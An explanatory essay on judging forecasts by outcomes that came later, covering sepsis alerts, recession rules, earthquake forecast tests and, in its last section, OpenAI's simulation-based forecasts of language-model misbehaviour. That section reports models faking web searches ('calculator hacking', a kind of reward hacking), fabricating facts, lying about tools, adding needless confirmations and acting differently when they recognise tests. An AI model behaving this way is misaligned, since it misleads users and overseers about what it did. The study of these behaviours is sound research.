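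An antibiotic order is a good sign of sepsis because doctors give antibiotics to patients they think have it. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at noon, the order raises the patient's sepsis score at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria at 3:00. A test that compares scores with the formal criteria counts this as a hit with almost three hours of lead time, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose.

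In 2024, Michigan researchers tested the first version of the sepsis model with and without scores from after clinicians had begun to act. Its AUC was 0.62 with those scores and 0.47 without them. The model therefore did no better than guessing before clinicians acted, when a warning would have given them new information.

This is a form of leakage that can persist in live use. The record already contained the doctor's opinion, even though the model used only what was in the record at each moment, as a proper backtest requires.

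#### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. Epic trained this version using Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. By August 2025, organizations running 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations were still using the first.

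Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 visits at four US health systems, all from after each health system began using it. For comparison, they set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
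| AUC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead time (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version from its own tests at three sites, so this time the developer's figures held up. The AUC fell only slightly when the researchers limited the analysis to scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. On the same patients, the first version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and, at the same sensitivity, about half the precision.

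A model with a good AUC can still produce many false alarms. MetroHealth had the highest AUC of the four but lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. Based on the table, the model would have flagged about 19% of visits at Michigan and 5% at MetroHealth. Each hospital also needs its own threshold. Alerting at a score of 37 caught 60% of cases at Emory, but Michigan would have had to alert at 14 to catch the same share.

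In these figures, an alert is correct if sepsis followed at any later point in the stay. At Oregon, a quarter of the correct alerts came more than 81 hours before sepsis, which is probably too early to help a nurse decide what to do. Wong and colleagues therefore also checked whether sepsis began within four hours of each score. By that standard, the AUC was 0.75 to 0.86, and staff would have had to respond to 24 to 69 high scores to find one case. The researchers recommend silencing repeat alerts.

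The test also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of evaluation and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using scores from that period. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If we count them as misses, sensitivity falls from 60% to 54% at Emory and to 42% at Michigan. Doctors may not need a forecast for someone who arrives already septic, but the 60% figure overstates the share of all sepsis cases that the model catches.

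*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* covers the sepsis model and four other Epic models, including models of patient deterioration and readmission. It finds that their AUCs in outside tests were lower than Epic's own figures and varied widely.

#### Fewer deaths after a rollout

A hospital may care less about an alert's AUC than about whether patients survive. Xi (2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*) summarizes a study by Nahass and colleagues of an AI alert that automatically called a hospital's rapid response team, which treats patients who are getting worse. After the hospital introduced the alert, fewer inpatients died and the team went out more often.

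This is evidence about the whole program, including the alert, the team and the extra visits. Suppose that 200 of a hospital's 10,000 patients would die without a visit from the team, and that a visit prevents one in five of those deaths. A skilled alert that sends the team to 2,000 patients, including 120 of the 200, would save 24 lives. An alert that picks 6,000 patients at random would also reach about 120 of the 200, and so save about as many lives.

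Deaths fall by 12% in both hospitals, although the second alert has no predictive skill. Deaths might also fall because the hospital trained its staff or hired more nurses when it introduced the alert. Even an alert with predictive skill saves nobody if staff ignore it or have no effective treatment to offer.

A hospital deciding whether to copy the program should care about the deaths, if the comparison with earlier patients is fair. But it needs to know the score's predictive skill if it wants to use the score for another purpose, such as deciding who can safely leave intensive care.

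### The Sahm rule

A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) decides when US recessions begin and end, but it often does so many months afterward. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a much faster rule. It signals a recession when the average unemployment rate of the past three months is at least half a percentage point above its lowest three-month average of the past year.

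Daniel (2024) reports in *This recession indicator is flashing red* that the rule had a perfect record on recessions since the early 1970s. Sahm chose its details, such as the half-point threshold and the three-month average, when the dates of those recessions were known. The starting year also matters. Michaillat (2025) notes in *Early and Accurate Recession Detection Using Classifiers on the Anticipation-Precision Frontier* that the rule fails before 1960.

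There have been seven recessions since 1973. Seven correct alarms in a row are compatible with a precision as low as 59%, by the same calculation as for six hits in six crises. The evidence is weaker still because Sahm already knew about most of those recessions when she devised the rule.

US unemployment rose from 3.4% in April 2023 to 4.3% in July 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024). The July figure pushed the Sahm indicator from 0.43 to 0.53, just past the threshold, and stock prices fell sharply on the day of its release.

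No official recession followed. As of June 2026, NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* listed February 2020 as the latest peak in economic activity and April 2020 as the latest trough. The committee could still declare a recession for 2024, but it has never taken much longer than a year to announce one.

A few days before the alarm, Fortune (2024) reported Sahm's view that the rule was probably overstating the weakness of the labor market, because the pandemic and immigration had changed the supply of workers. Unemployment can rise because people lose jobs or because more people start looking for them, and 420,000 people joined the labor force that July. Sahm's explanation is more credible because she gave it in advance, but it also means that her own judgment, which drew on other data, was more accurate than the rule.

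Another defense of the rule is based on its purpose. Krugman, in *Keep Sahm and carry on*, points out that Sahm meant it to show that a recession is already underway, not to predict one. Employ America, a policy group, adds that she originally proposed it as a trigger for automatic government support. For that purpose, an occasional false alarm may be acceptable in exchange for speed.

One false alarm in eight leaves a precision of 88%, which is still very good. The record looks weaker if we count only the two alarms since Sahm published the rule. One came in the pandemic recession of 2020, which was obvious without the rule, and the other was the false alarm in 2024.

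### Two million perfect rules

Michaillat wanted to improve on rules like Sahm's by adding data on job vacancies, which fall in recessions as unemployment rises. Michaillat had a computer generate millions of rules that varied in how they smoothed and combined the two series and in the threshold they used. More than two million of them detected all 15 US recessions from 1929 to 2021 without a false alarm.

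Perfect rules exist in other data too. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) finds 1,844,564 of them, and *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) finds 137,457 for the United States. These totals count neighboring thresholds as separate rules, so they greatly exaggerate the number of different ideas that worked.

Michaillat chose among the two million rules by comparing how early each had detected past recessions and how consistent its timing had been. Seven rules offered the best combinations of early detection and consistency and had timing errors with a standard deviation below three months. By May 2025, five of the seven had signaled a recession, and Michaillat put the probability that one was underway at 71%. In a July 2025 blog post, *Recession Detection Along the Anticipation-Precision Frontier*, he called this "an unambiguous signal".

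The 71% is essentially the share of rules that had signaled, five out of seven. After a rule signals, the method allows for uncertainty about when the recession started, but it soon treats the recession as certain because none of the selected rules had ever raised a false alarm. The seven rules also process the same two series in similar ways, so agreement among five of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent sources.

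#### The checks on overfitting

Michaillat knew that such a large search could overfit and ran two kinds of check. One tested whether the same algorithm could detect the 15 deaths of US first ladies between 1929 and 2021, which have nothing to do with the labor market. It failed completely, and its timing errors had a standard deviation of over 40 years. The search was therefore not flexible enough to fit just any list of dates.

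That test doesn't cover the hardest part of the problem, though, which is separating the mildest recession from the worst slowdown that wasn't a recession. Unemployment rises a lot in most recessions, so rules that detect them are fairly easy to find. But a search can overfit the boundary between recessions and slowdowns even if it can't find a rule that fits first ladies' deaths.

The other check was a set of backtests. Rules selected from data up to 1984 detected all four later recessions up to 2021 without a false alarm, which is good evidence that the rules detect recessions. But the same rules gave an 83% probability of a recession in 2025, so they were wrong in the same way as the newer ones.

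#### What happened to the 71%

According to the blog post, if there turned out to be no recession, Michaillat would retrain the algorithm, which would eliminate the rules that had raised false alarms, and we would learn that detecting recessions from labor data is harder than it had seemed.

In October 2026 Michaillat published a rewritten paper, *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, that treats the slowdown of 2023 and 2024 as a false alarm. The new search covers 10,000 thresholds for each of 95,832 indicators. Each indicator now counts at most once, with a lower threshold for a possible recession and an upper one for a certain one, and only 1,028 perfect rules remain.

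Michaillat also counted how many rules kept a perfect record as each new episode entered the data:

| New episode | Perfect before | Still perfect after |
|---|---|---|
| Recessions of 1980 and 1981–82 | 5,797 | 1,974 (34%) |
| Recession of 1990–91 | 1,974 | 1,930 (98%) |
| Recession of 2001 | 1,930 | 1,917 (99%) |
| Recession of 2008–09 | 1,917 | 1,917 (100%) |
| Recession of 2020 | 1,917 | 1,521 (79%) |
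| Slowdown of 2023–24 | 1,521 | 1,028 (68%) |

Nearly half of the rules that had survived three recessions by 2015 failed in the next two episodes. An economist looking at these figures in 2015 could reasonably have concluded that a perfect record was reliable, since 97% of the rules had survived up to then. Even the later count understates the failures, because a rule can stay on the list if its thresholds are changed after the event.

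The paper also simulates what the algorithm would have done at each point since 1978 with only earlier data. The algorithm would have detected all six recessions, with a first warning an average of 5.2 months before the NBER's announcement. It would also have chosen the same rule every time from 1995 to 2022, and that rule gave a 100% probability of recession in July 2024.

Six correct alarms out of seven is a useful record, but it isn't fully independent because Michaillat designed the indicators and the simulation after seeing all seven episodes. However, Michaillat points out that a perfect record is hard to achieve with the wrong data, since none of the 4,356 indicators based on unemployment alone had one.

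The simulation also compared 34 methods of choosing among perfect rules. The seven worst methods all picked the rules that had given the earliest warnings on past data, which Michaillat says is how people usually design recession rules. The worst method picked only the single earliest rule, whose monthly recession probabilities for 2023 and 2024 added up to 23 out of a possible 24.

The new algorithm gave a 0% probability of recession for January to August 2026. It also gives 0% for 2023 and 2024, but only because Michaillat trained it to. Its indicator reached 0.47 percentage points in that slowdown, so the lower threshold is now set there. The upper threshold is 0.53, because the indicator peaked at that level in one past recession. Only 0.06 percentage points now separate a slowdown from a recession, and the indicator may well rise into or above that gap in the next mild slowdown.

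### Alarms that change the outcome

The Sahm rule's 2024 alarm is hard to defend by arguing that the danger was real and interest rate cuts averted it. Sahm told Fortune that August that rate cuts should help prevent a recession, and the Federal Reserve cut rates in September. But the rule is supposed to detect recessions that have already started, and rate cuts usually take many months to affect employment. This defense would be more plausible for a system that warns a year ahead.

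The effect is easier to calculate in hospitals. The skilled alert from the earlier example flags 2,000 patients, including 120 of the 200 who would otherwise die, so its sensitivity is 60%. If the response team saves 24 of the 120, the hospital records 96 deaths among flagged patients and 80 among the others, and the sensitivity appears to be 96/176, or 55%. If the team saved all 120, the alert would appear to have missed every death and raised only false alarms.

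An alarm can also help produce the event it predicts. Under the version of Sepsis-3 that Wong and colleagues used, a patient counts as having sepsis only if clinicians have ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both for a patient with failing organs, and the alert then counts as a correct prediction. The effect was probably not large in their study, since the rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the hospitals introduced the model.

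Hospitals can reduce these problems by running a new model without showing anyone its scores before they switch on the alerts. They can also show alerts for a random half of high-scoring patients. Outcomes among the patients whose alerts stay hidden show how well the score predicts sepsis, and comparing the two halves shows what the alerts achieve. Withholding sepsis alerts raises ethical problems if doctors already have good reason to trust them. Recession warnings cannot be tested this way, because a central bank cannot withhold a warning from a random half of the economy.

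### Which failures become famous

We can't use these three cases to estimate how often systems with good retrospective results fail in use. Google Flu Trends and the first Epic model are well known largely because they failed. A flu model that worked for ten years would have attracted fewer papers. Choosing these two failures as examples is therefore selection on the outcome, the same mistake as judging an alarm only on famous crises.

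The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because the systems that nobody studied may be worse than the ones that became famous for failing. A hospital that switches off a useless alert has little reason to publish the result, and outside researchers mostly evaluate products that many hospitals have bought.

To estimate a failure rate, someone would have to list warning systems when they come into use, before anyone knows how they will perform, and follow every one. IMF staff did this on a small scale with currency-crisis models, which they began tracking in 1999.

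## Earthquake forecasts tested against later earthquakes

Seismologists have tested forecasting models this way on a much larger scale. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), which started in California in 2007, collects forecasts before the earthquakes happen and scores them by rules the participants agreed on beforehand. By 2018 it was testing more than 400 models and model versions around the world, according to *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* (Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues, 2018).

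Over several decades, researchers reported many precursors they had found in the records of past earthquakes. The disputed GPS signal is a recent example. *State of the art on short-term earthquake forecasting and preparation in Italy* describes the early work as "wishful data mining". Schorlemmer and colleagues write that peer review could not settle many of the resulting disputes. Researchers chose their own regions, periods, magnitude scales and datasets, which often made their models hard to compare. Holding back some of the old data for testing didn't solve the problem either, because the modelers might already have seen it.

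### Forecasts with nothing left to adjust

CSEP grew out of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) project, whose participants submitted forecasts for California before January 1, 2006, to be tested against earthquakes over the next five years. Sachs, Lee and colleagues, in *Implications of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models test of earthquake forecasts*, call the test the first competitive comparison of prospective earthquake forecasts.

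The organizers divided California and its surroundings into 7,682 map cells, each about 10 km across, and magnitudes from 4.95 upward into steps of 0.1. Modelers had to state how many earthquakes they expected in each cell and magnitude step over the whole period. The outcomes came from an official earthquake catalog that neither modelers nor testers could reinterpret, so a modeler whose forecast failed couldn't argue afterward that an earthquake was the wrong type or just outside the region.

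Tests of daily forecasts also have to prevent researchers from adjusting their models along the way. *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which research groups handed over their computer code and the testing center ran it every day without them. The code received the earthquakes recorded up to midnight and produced a forecast for the next 24 hours. Nobody updated the models' parameters during the experiment.

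New models for California are also compared with a reference model, HKJ, named after Helmstetter, Kagan and Jackson. It was the best of the RELM forecasts in the first five years, although it uses no information about faults. It spreads the location of each earthquake of magnitude 2 or more since 1981 over the surrounding area, using a smaller area where earthquakes are dense. It therefore forecasts larger earthquakes where there have been many small ones.

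### Likelihood and information gain

CSEP's main scores measure how probable a forecast made the earthquakes that actually occurred. If a forecast expects λ earthquakes in a cell, the usual assumption (a Poisson distribution) gives the probability of exactly n as

P(n) = e^(−λ) × λⁿ / n!

Suppose a map has four cells, and a reference forecast and a rival both expect four earthquakes in total. Four earthquakes then occur:

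| Cell | Reference expects | Rival expects | Earthquakes | Probability under reference | Probability under rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.184 | 0.271 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.303 |
| D | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.607 |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives 0.0092 for the reference and 0.0183 for the rival, so the rival made the actual record twice as likely. The information gain per earthquake is the natural logarithm of that ratio divided by the number of earthquakes, or ln 2 / 4 = 0.17. The expected numbers alone give the same answer:

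information gain per earthquake = [sum over earthquakes of ln(rival rate / reference rate) − (rival total − reference total)] / number of earthquakes

A gain of 0 means the two forecasts did equally well, and a negative gain means the reference did better. Subtracting the difference in totals prevents a modeler from beating the reference just by raising every rate. A forecast that doubled every reference rate would score −0.31 here.

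The score also penalizes overconfidence. If the rival had expected 0.01 earthquakes in cell C and 0.99 in cell D, the single earthquake in C would have lowered its gain from 0.17 to −0.80. CSEP judges whether a gain could be luck by calculating a confidence interval from how much the logarithms vary between earthquakes.

### Hybrids that beat the reference on past earthquakes

None of the other RELM models beat HKJ, but some used information that it lacks, such as GPS measurements of how the ground is deforming. Rhoades, Gerstenberger and colleagues (2014), in *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models II*, tried to add that information by multiplying HKJ's rate in each cell by a factor that depends on a second model:

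hybrid rate = HKJ rate × e^(a + b × [ln(1 + second model's rate)]^c)

Rhoades and colleagues chose a, b and c to fit the earthquakes of 2006 to 2010. There were 31 in all of California and 20 to 22 in the southern regions that some models covered. Setting a and b to zero turns the hybrid into HKJ, so a fitted hybrid can't do worse than HKJ on those earthquakes. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for the three adjustable numbers, using a version of Akaike's correction for small samples.

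Even after the penalty, five of the 14 two-model hybrids were significantly better than HKJ, whereas chance alone would make about one in 20 appear so. The five successes weren't independent, though, because the hybrids shared a reference model and many earthquakes. Rhoades and colleagues warned that retrospective testing is "a poor substitute for prospective testing" and submitted the 14 hybrids, plus two that combined three models, to CSEP.

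Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*, scored all 16 on the 40 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more from 2011 to 2020. None was significantly more informative than HKJ. Three of the hybrids had looked especially promising:

| Second model in the hybrid | Gain over HKJ on the fitted earthquakes | Gain after the penalty | Gain in 2011–2020 |
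|---|---|---|---|
| Plate motion, GPS and faults | 0.37 | 0.25 | −0.42 |
| Fluctuations in earthquake activity | 0.36 | 0.25 | −0.71 |
| GPS strain (southern California) | 0.74 | 0.57 | −0.68 |

A score of −0.68 means that the hybrid gave the earthquake record about half the probability per earthquake that HKJ did. The penalty was much too small. It lowered the three gains by 0.11 to 0.17, but they actually fell by 0.79 to 1.42.

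In the statewide test, the two hybrids that did best on the later earthquakes had the worst retrospective scores in 2014. Their second models had improved the fit so little that, after the penalty, both hybrids scored significantly below HKJ. But the second models had also barely changed HKJ's map, and both hybrids scored about the same as HKJ on the later earthquakes. A researcher who chose among the statewide hybrids by retrospective score would have picked hybrids that later did much worse.

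Bayona and colleagues think the reversal happened mainly because the best values of a, b and c are unstable when so few earthquakes determine them. They also suggest that HKJ had an advantage because no large earthquakes struck the major faults in those ten years, and that some of the second models had become less accurate. The last explanation can't account for the GPS strain hybrid, whose decline seems to have come from the fitting of a, b and c. On its own, the strain model improved relative to HKJ, from −0.53 to −0.29, while the hybrid that used it fell from 0.57 to −0.68.

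### Whether 40 earthquakes were enough

A test on 40 earthquakes could easily miss a real advantage. In 2014 the two statewide gains of 0.25 fell just short of significance on 31 earthquakes, which implies a standard error of a little over 0.12. With 40 earthquakes of similar variability, the standard error would be about 0.11, and a hybrid with a true gain of 0.25 would have a roughly 60% chance of a significant result. The test was even less likely to detect a real gain for the GPS strain hybrid, because only 13 of the later earthquakes fell in its region.

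The lack of a significant improvement is therefore weak evidence by itself, but the size of the negative scores is stronger evidence. With a standard error of 0.11, a score of −0.42 is about six standard errors below a true gain of 0.25.

That calculation treats the earthquakes as independent, but they were not. Judging by the dates and locations that Bayona and colleagues list, 17 of the 40 came from three clusters, one in the Ridgecrest area of California and two in western Nevada. A hybrid that gave a low rate to one of those places lost points several times for a single mistake. I think the gains of 0.25 were too high, but I would not conclude that these hybrids would always do worse than HKJ.

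HKJ ranked first in this comparison but did not forecast the decade well. Many of the earthquakes struck where it had forecast few, and it failed CSEP's test of whether the locations were consistent with its map. Every model also forecast too many earthquakes. The region had 83 earthquakes of this size in the 1990s, about twice as many as in the test period.

Hybrid models may need more data. Bayona and colleagues point to GEAR1, a global model that multiplies a map of past earthquakes by a map of strain measured by GPS. Its developers fitted it to 1,085 earthquakes instead of 31, and it has continued to outperform both its components on 651 later earthquakes.

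CSEP has not yet settled how long a test must run. Schorlemmer and colleagues note that a single earthquake can refute a forecast that assigned it zero probability, but that, strictly speaking, nobody can confirm a 50-year forecast until the 50 years are over.

### Ten years of next-day forecasts

Smaller earthquakes are much more common, so forecasts of them are easier to test. From August 2007 to August 2018, CSEP's computers produced 51,625 next-day forecasts for California. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) used 597 earthquakes to score 21 models that forecast earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 and above.

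Many of these models are versions of ETAS (Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence) or a similar model called STEP. In these models, each earthquake raises the expected rate of later earthquakes nearby, and the increase then fades in a regular way. Agencies in Italy and New Zealand use such models to inform the public.

Of the 21 models, 20 passed a test of the total number of earthquakes, 15 passed a test of their locations, and 20 passed the stricter of two tests of their magnitudes. The first result depends heavily on the choice of test. Only two models passed when the researchers assumed a Poisson distribution, and the other 18 passed only with a negative binomial distribution, which allows for more variation. The preprint, *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, reported that about a quarter of the models matched the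 number of earthquakes, while the published paper reports about 95%.

Allowing for more variation is reasonable, since Werner and colleagues had already found that Italian earthquake counts vary far more than they would under a Poisson distribution. But a wider range is also more likely to contain the actual count. Only nine of the 21 models came within 20% of that count. Even when forecasts are fixed in advance, researchers still have some freedom in how they describe the results.

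The comparison with HKJ is more informative. Here Bayona and colleagues measured the gain per map cell that had an earthquake. From January 2009 to September 2010, which included a magnitude 7.2 earthquake and its aftershocks, the best two models gained about 5.85 over HKJ, meaning they gave the record about 350 times the probability that HKJ did for each such cell. From October 2016 to August 2018, a calmer period, the best gain was about 1.9. In a few months of 2012 that included an earthquake swarm, even the best model's gain of 0.81 was not significant.

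HKJ's map never changes, so a model that reacts to a large earthquake forecasts the aftershocks much better than HKJ does. This skill is real, and it is useful to anyone deciding whether to enter a damaged building. But on the days when the four main sequences began, every model available at the time forecast too few earthquakes. The models had little to react to before the first large shock, so they are much better at forecasting aftershocks than at warning of the shock itself.

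There is also less evidence for more damaging earthquakes. *Supplementary material to "Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency"* compares six models for magnitude 4.95 and above, using only seven earthquakes from one period and six from the other. Models that do well in California also may not do well elsewhere. Bayona and colleagues report that ETAS and STEP significantly overestimated the number of earthquakes in the three months after the 2016 Kaikōura earthquake in New Zealand.

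### Italy, New Zealand and a global model

The ten-year forecast period for Italy has also ended. In *Evaluation of a Decade-Long Prospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in Italy*, Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues found that the best models used information about faults and more than 100 years of earthquake records. The rankings were stable over time, which suggests that ten years may be enough to separate good models from poor ones in Italy. None of the models adequately described how earthquakes cluster in space.

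An evaluation of the first five years had a similar result. Taroni, Marzocchi and colleagues (2018) reported in *Prospective CSEP Evaluation of 1‐Day, 3‐Month, and 5‐Yr Earthquake Forecasts* that the best five-year models took account of faults and historical earthquakes. Models that relied on modern instrumental records and on local differences in the ratio of small to large earthquakes did poorly.

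But the ranking changed when *Are Regionally Calibrated Seismicity Models More Informative than Global Models?* (Bayona, Savran and colleagues, 2023) scored the Italian models on earthquakes from 2014 to 2021. The two best models in this test used only instrumental records from the mid-1980s onward. The test included just 11 earthquakes and began after the 2012 Emilia sequence, which had contributed 11 to the earlier experiment. The rankings may have been stable over the full ten years partly because the Emilia earthquakes came early and counted in every later score.

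The same study compared regional models with GEAR1 in three places. GEAR1 came first in New Zealand, second in California and third in Italy, although the local modelers had more detailed data. In New Zealand it may have benefited from newer data, since it used earthquakes up to 2013 and the data for most of the local models stopped at 2006. HKJ came first in California, with a gain of about 1.0 over GEAR1. This is only partly new evidence for HKJ, because about 32 of the 38 Californian earthquakes were also in the test of the hybrids.

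Models that used small earthquakes to forecast the locations of larger ones did well in several of these tests, in California and, from 2014 to 2021, in Italy. Models with moderate smoothing also did well in several. Spreading a forecast too evenly made it less informative, and concentrating it in a few cells lowered its score sharply when an earthquake struck elsewhere.

The next-day experiment compared two versions of ETAS that differ only in how widely they smooth past earthquakes. The version with finer smoothing did significantly better from 2013 to 2016. The value of fault information is less clear, since it helped in the ten-year Italian experiment but not in California, where few of the test earthquakes struck the major faults.

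### Newer models on the archived decade

CSEP has published its next-day forecasts so that researchers can compare new models with them. *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for UCERF3-ETAS, a model that combines aftershock forecasting with long-term probabilities for known faults. The researchers ran it for each day from August 2008 to August 2018, giving it only the earthquakes before that day. It did better than the archived models in most periods, but during swarms it did no better, and sometimes worse, than models with a more flexible statistical form.

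The archived models made their forecasts before the earthquakes, but UCERF3-ETAS made its forecasts afterward, in a backtest. *Evaluation of 10 Years of UCERF3-ETAS Next-day Forecasts* (Serafini, Werner and colleagues, 2025), an earlier presentation of the work, calls the UCERF3-ETAS forecasts "retrospective". Papers on UCERF3 appeared between 2014 and 2017, when much of the decade had already passed, so its developers could learn from earthquakes that happened after the oldest archived models were built.

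UCERF3-ETAS may well be the better model, but this comparison can't show whether its advantage comes from better science or from later knowledge. To find out, CSEP would have to run a fixed version of the model alongside the older ones on new earthquakes. That would take a lot of computing, since each daily forecast in the backtest consisted of 100,000 simulated earthquake catalogs. The US Geological Survey has run the model only on demand, after notable earthquakes.

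The archive will also become a weaker test as researchers reuse it. Serafini and colleagues suggest using it to track improvements in models over time. A modeler who tries 20 versions against the same 2007–2018 earthquakes and keeps the best one has fitted the model to that period.

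## Forecasts of AI misbehaviour fixed before the outcomes were seen

OpenAI has a method for predicting how often a new language model will misbehave after release. Its researchers tested the method on past releases with known outcomes and on one release whose outcomes they had not yet examined. The method had an impressive success in the retrospective test with a behaviour called calculator hacking, but its blinded forecast for the same behaviour was too low by a factor of 21.

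### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Before releasing a model, developers usually test it on prompts they wrote or selected to provoke bad behavior. The results don't show how often the model will misbehave in ordinary use. Models can also recognize many of these tests, and may behave differently when they do.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), describe a method called Deployment Simulation, which uses real conversations instead:

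1. Researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, remove identifying information, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. A language model grades each reply for every known kind of misbehavior. The share of replies that show it is the forecast.
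5. After the release, the researchers grade real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

The replays seem realistic. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to guess whether a conversation came from a test, it guessed "test" for 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones. For conventional tests, the figure was at least 98.9%.

### The hit on calculator hacking

GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, sometimes used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, so a user might believe it had looked something up. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

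Williams and colleagues later replayed older conversations with GPT-5.1 and found that their audit would have surfaced the behavior before release. OpenAI's public announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), uses the same wording in one place but elsewhere says the method "was able to surface calculator hacking before release", which readers could easily take to mean that it did so at the time.

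The researchers call the result "limited positive evidence" about the audit's sensitivity because it concerns a single, fairly common behavior. One hit in one event is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 2.5%, by the calculation used earlier for six banking crises. The researchers also don't report how many harmless oddities the audit flagged alongside calculator hacking. Before the release, a safety team would have had to sort through all the flagged behaviors without knowing which one mattered.

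A second set of conversations gives the simulation some support. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. In these replays, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in actual use. But they were counting a behavior that OpenAI had already defined, so their result doesn't show that an audit would have discovered it.

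### What the researchers fixed, and when

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were types of harmful content, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing facts or lying about tools. The team registered three hypotheses:

- The forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that each rate stays the same as for GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study.
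- They would be more accurate than estimates from Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing test, which uses conversations that earlier models handled badly. This comparison covers nine kinds of harmful content.
- No new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies.

The team registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, which they say was just before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic, which changed the forecasts, and registered the new ones on April 20. The hypotheses, categories and scoring rule stayed the same. The real conversations used for scoring took place from March 12 to 26, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21.

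The April forecasts were therefore blind, although the outcomes already existed. Earthquake researchers use similar delayed tests, but here the forecasters' own employer held the data, so readers have to take the team's word that nobody looked at the outcomes first. OpenAI's announcement calls the predictions "pre-registered" and omits the change made after release.

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing against, both of which had favored the simulation. One had weakened the Challenging Prompts estimates, and the other had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. The table shows how the results changed. In it, p is the probability of a result at least as favorable if the two methods were equally good.

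| Version of the analysis | Against the last model's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of March 6 | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Blinded forecasts of April 20 | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| April forecasts, mistakes corrected | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The only forecasts that the team registered before release did not significantly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues base their conclusions on the last row but warn that its 0.047 is not a confirmatory result, because they corrected the figures after seeing the outcomes.

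### Against "same as last time"

The natural reference forecast for a new model is that nothing will change. The registered score for comparing it with the simulation is logarithmic, much like the one CSEP uses for earthquakes. For rare behaviors, with every rate given per 100,000 replies, the simulation's penalty relative to the no-change forecast is very nearly

penalty = (forecast − last rate) − observed rate × ln(forecast / last rate)

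A negative penalty means that the simulation did better. Five behaviors account for nearly all of the result:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +99.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | +13.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | −10.3 |
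| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −97.4 |

Over all 20 behaviors the penalties add up to +65, so the simulation did slightly worse than assuming no change. On calculator hacking, the no-change forecast was wrong by a factor of 3 and the simulation by a factor of 21. But the simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, and a no-change forecast can't predict any change. The simulation would have done better than the no-change forecast if the category of fabricated facts had been left out. Because the result depends so heavily on one or two categories, the test can't rule out a moderate advantage for either method.

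Two summary figures look much better. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI's announcement gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. The correlation covers 60 forecasts, including 40 retrospective ones for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For the 20 blinded forecasts alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88, and the median error is about a factor of 1.5.

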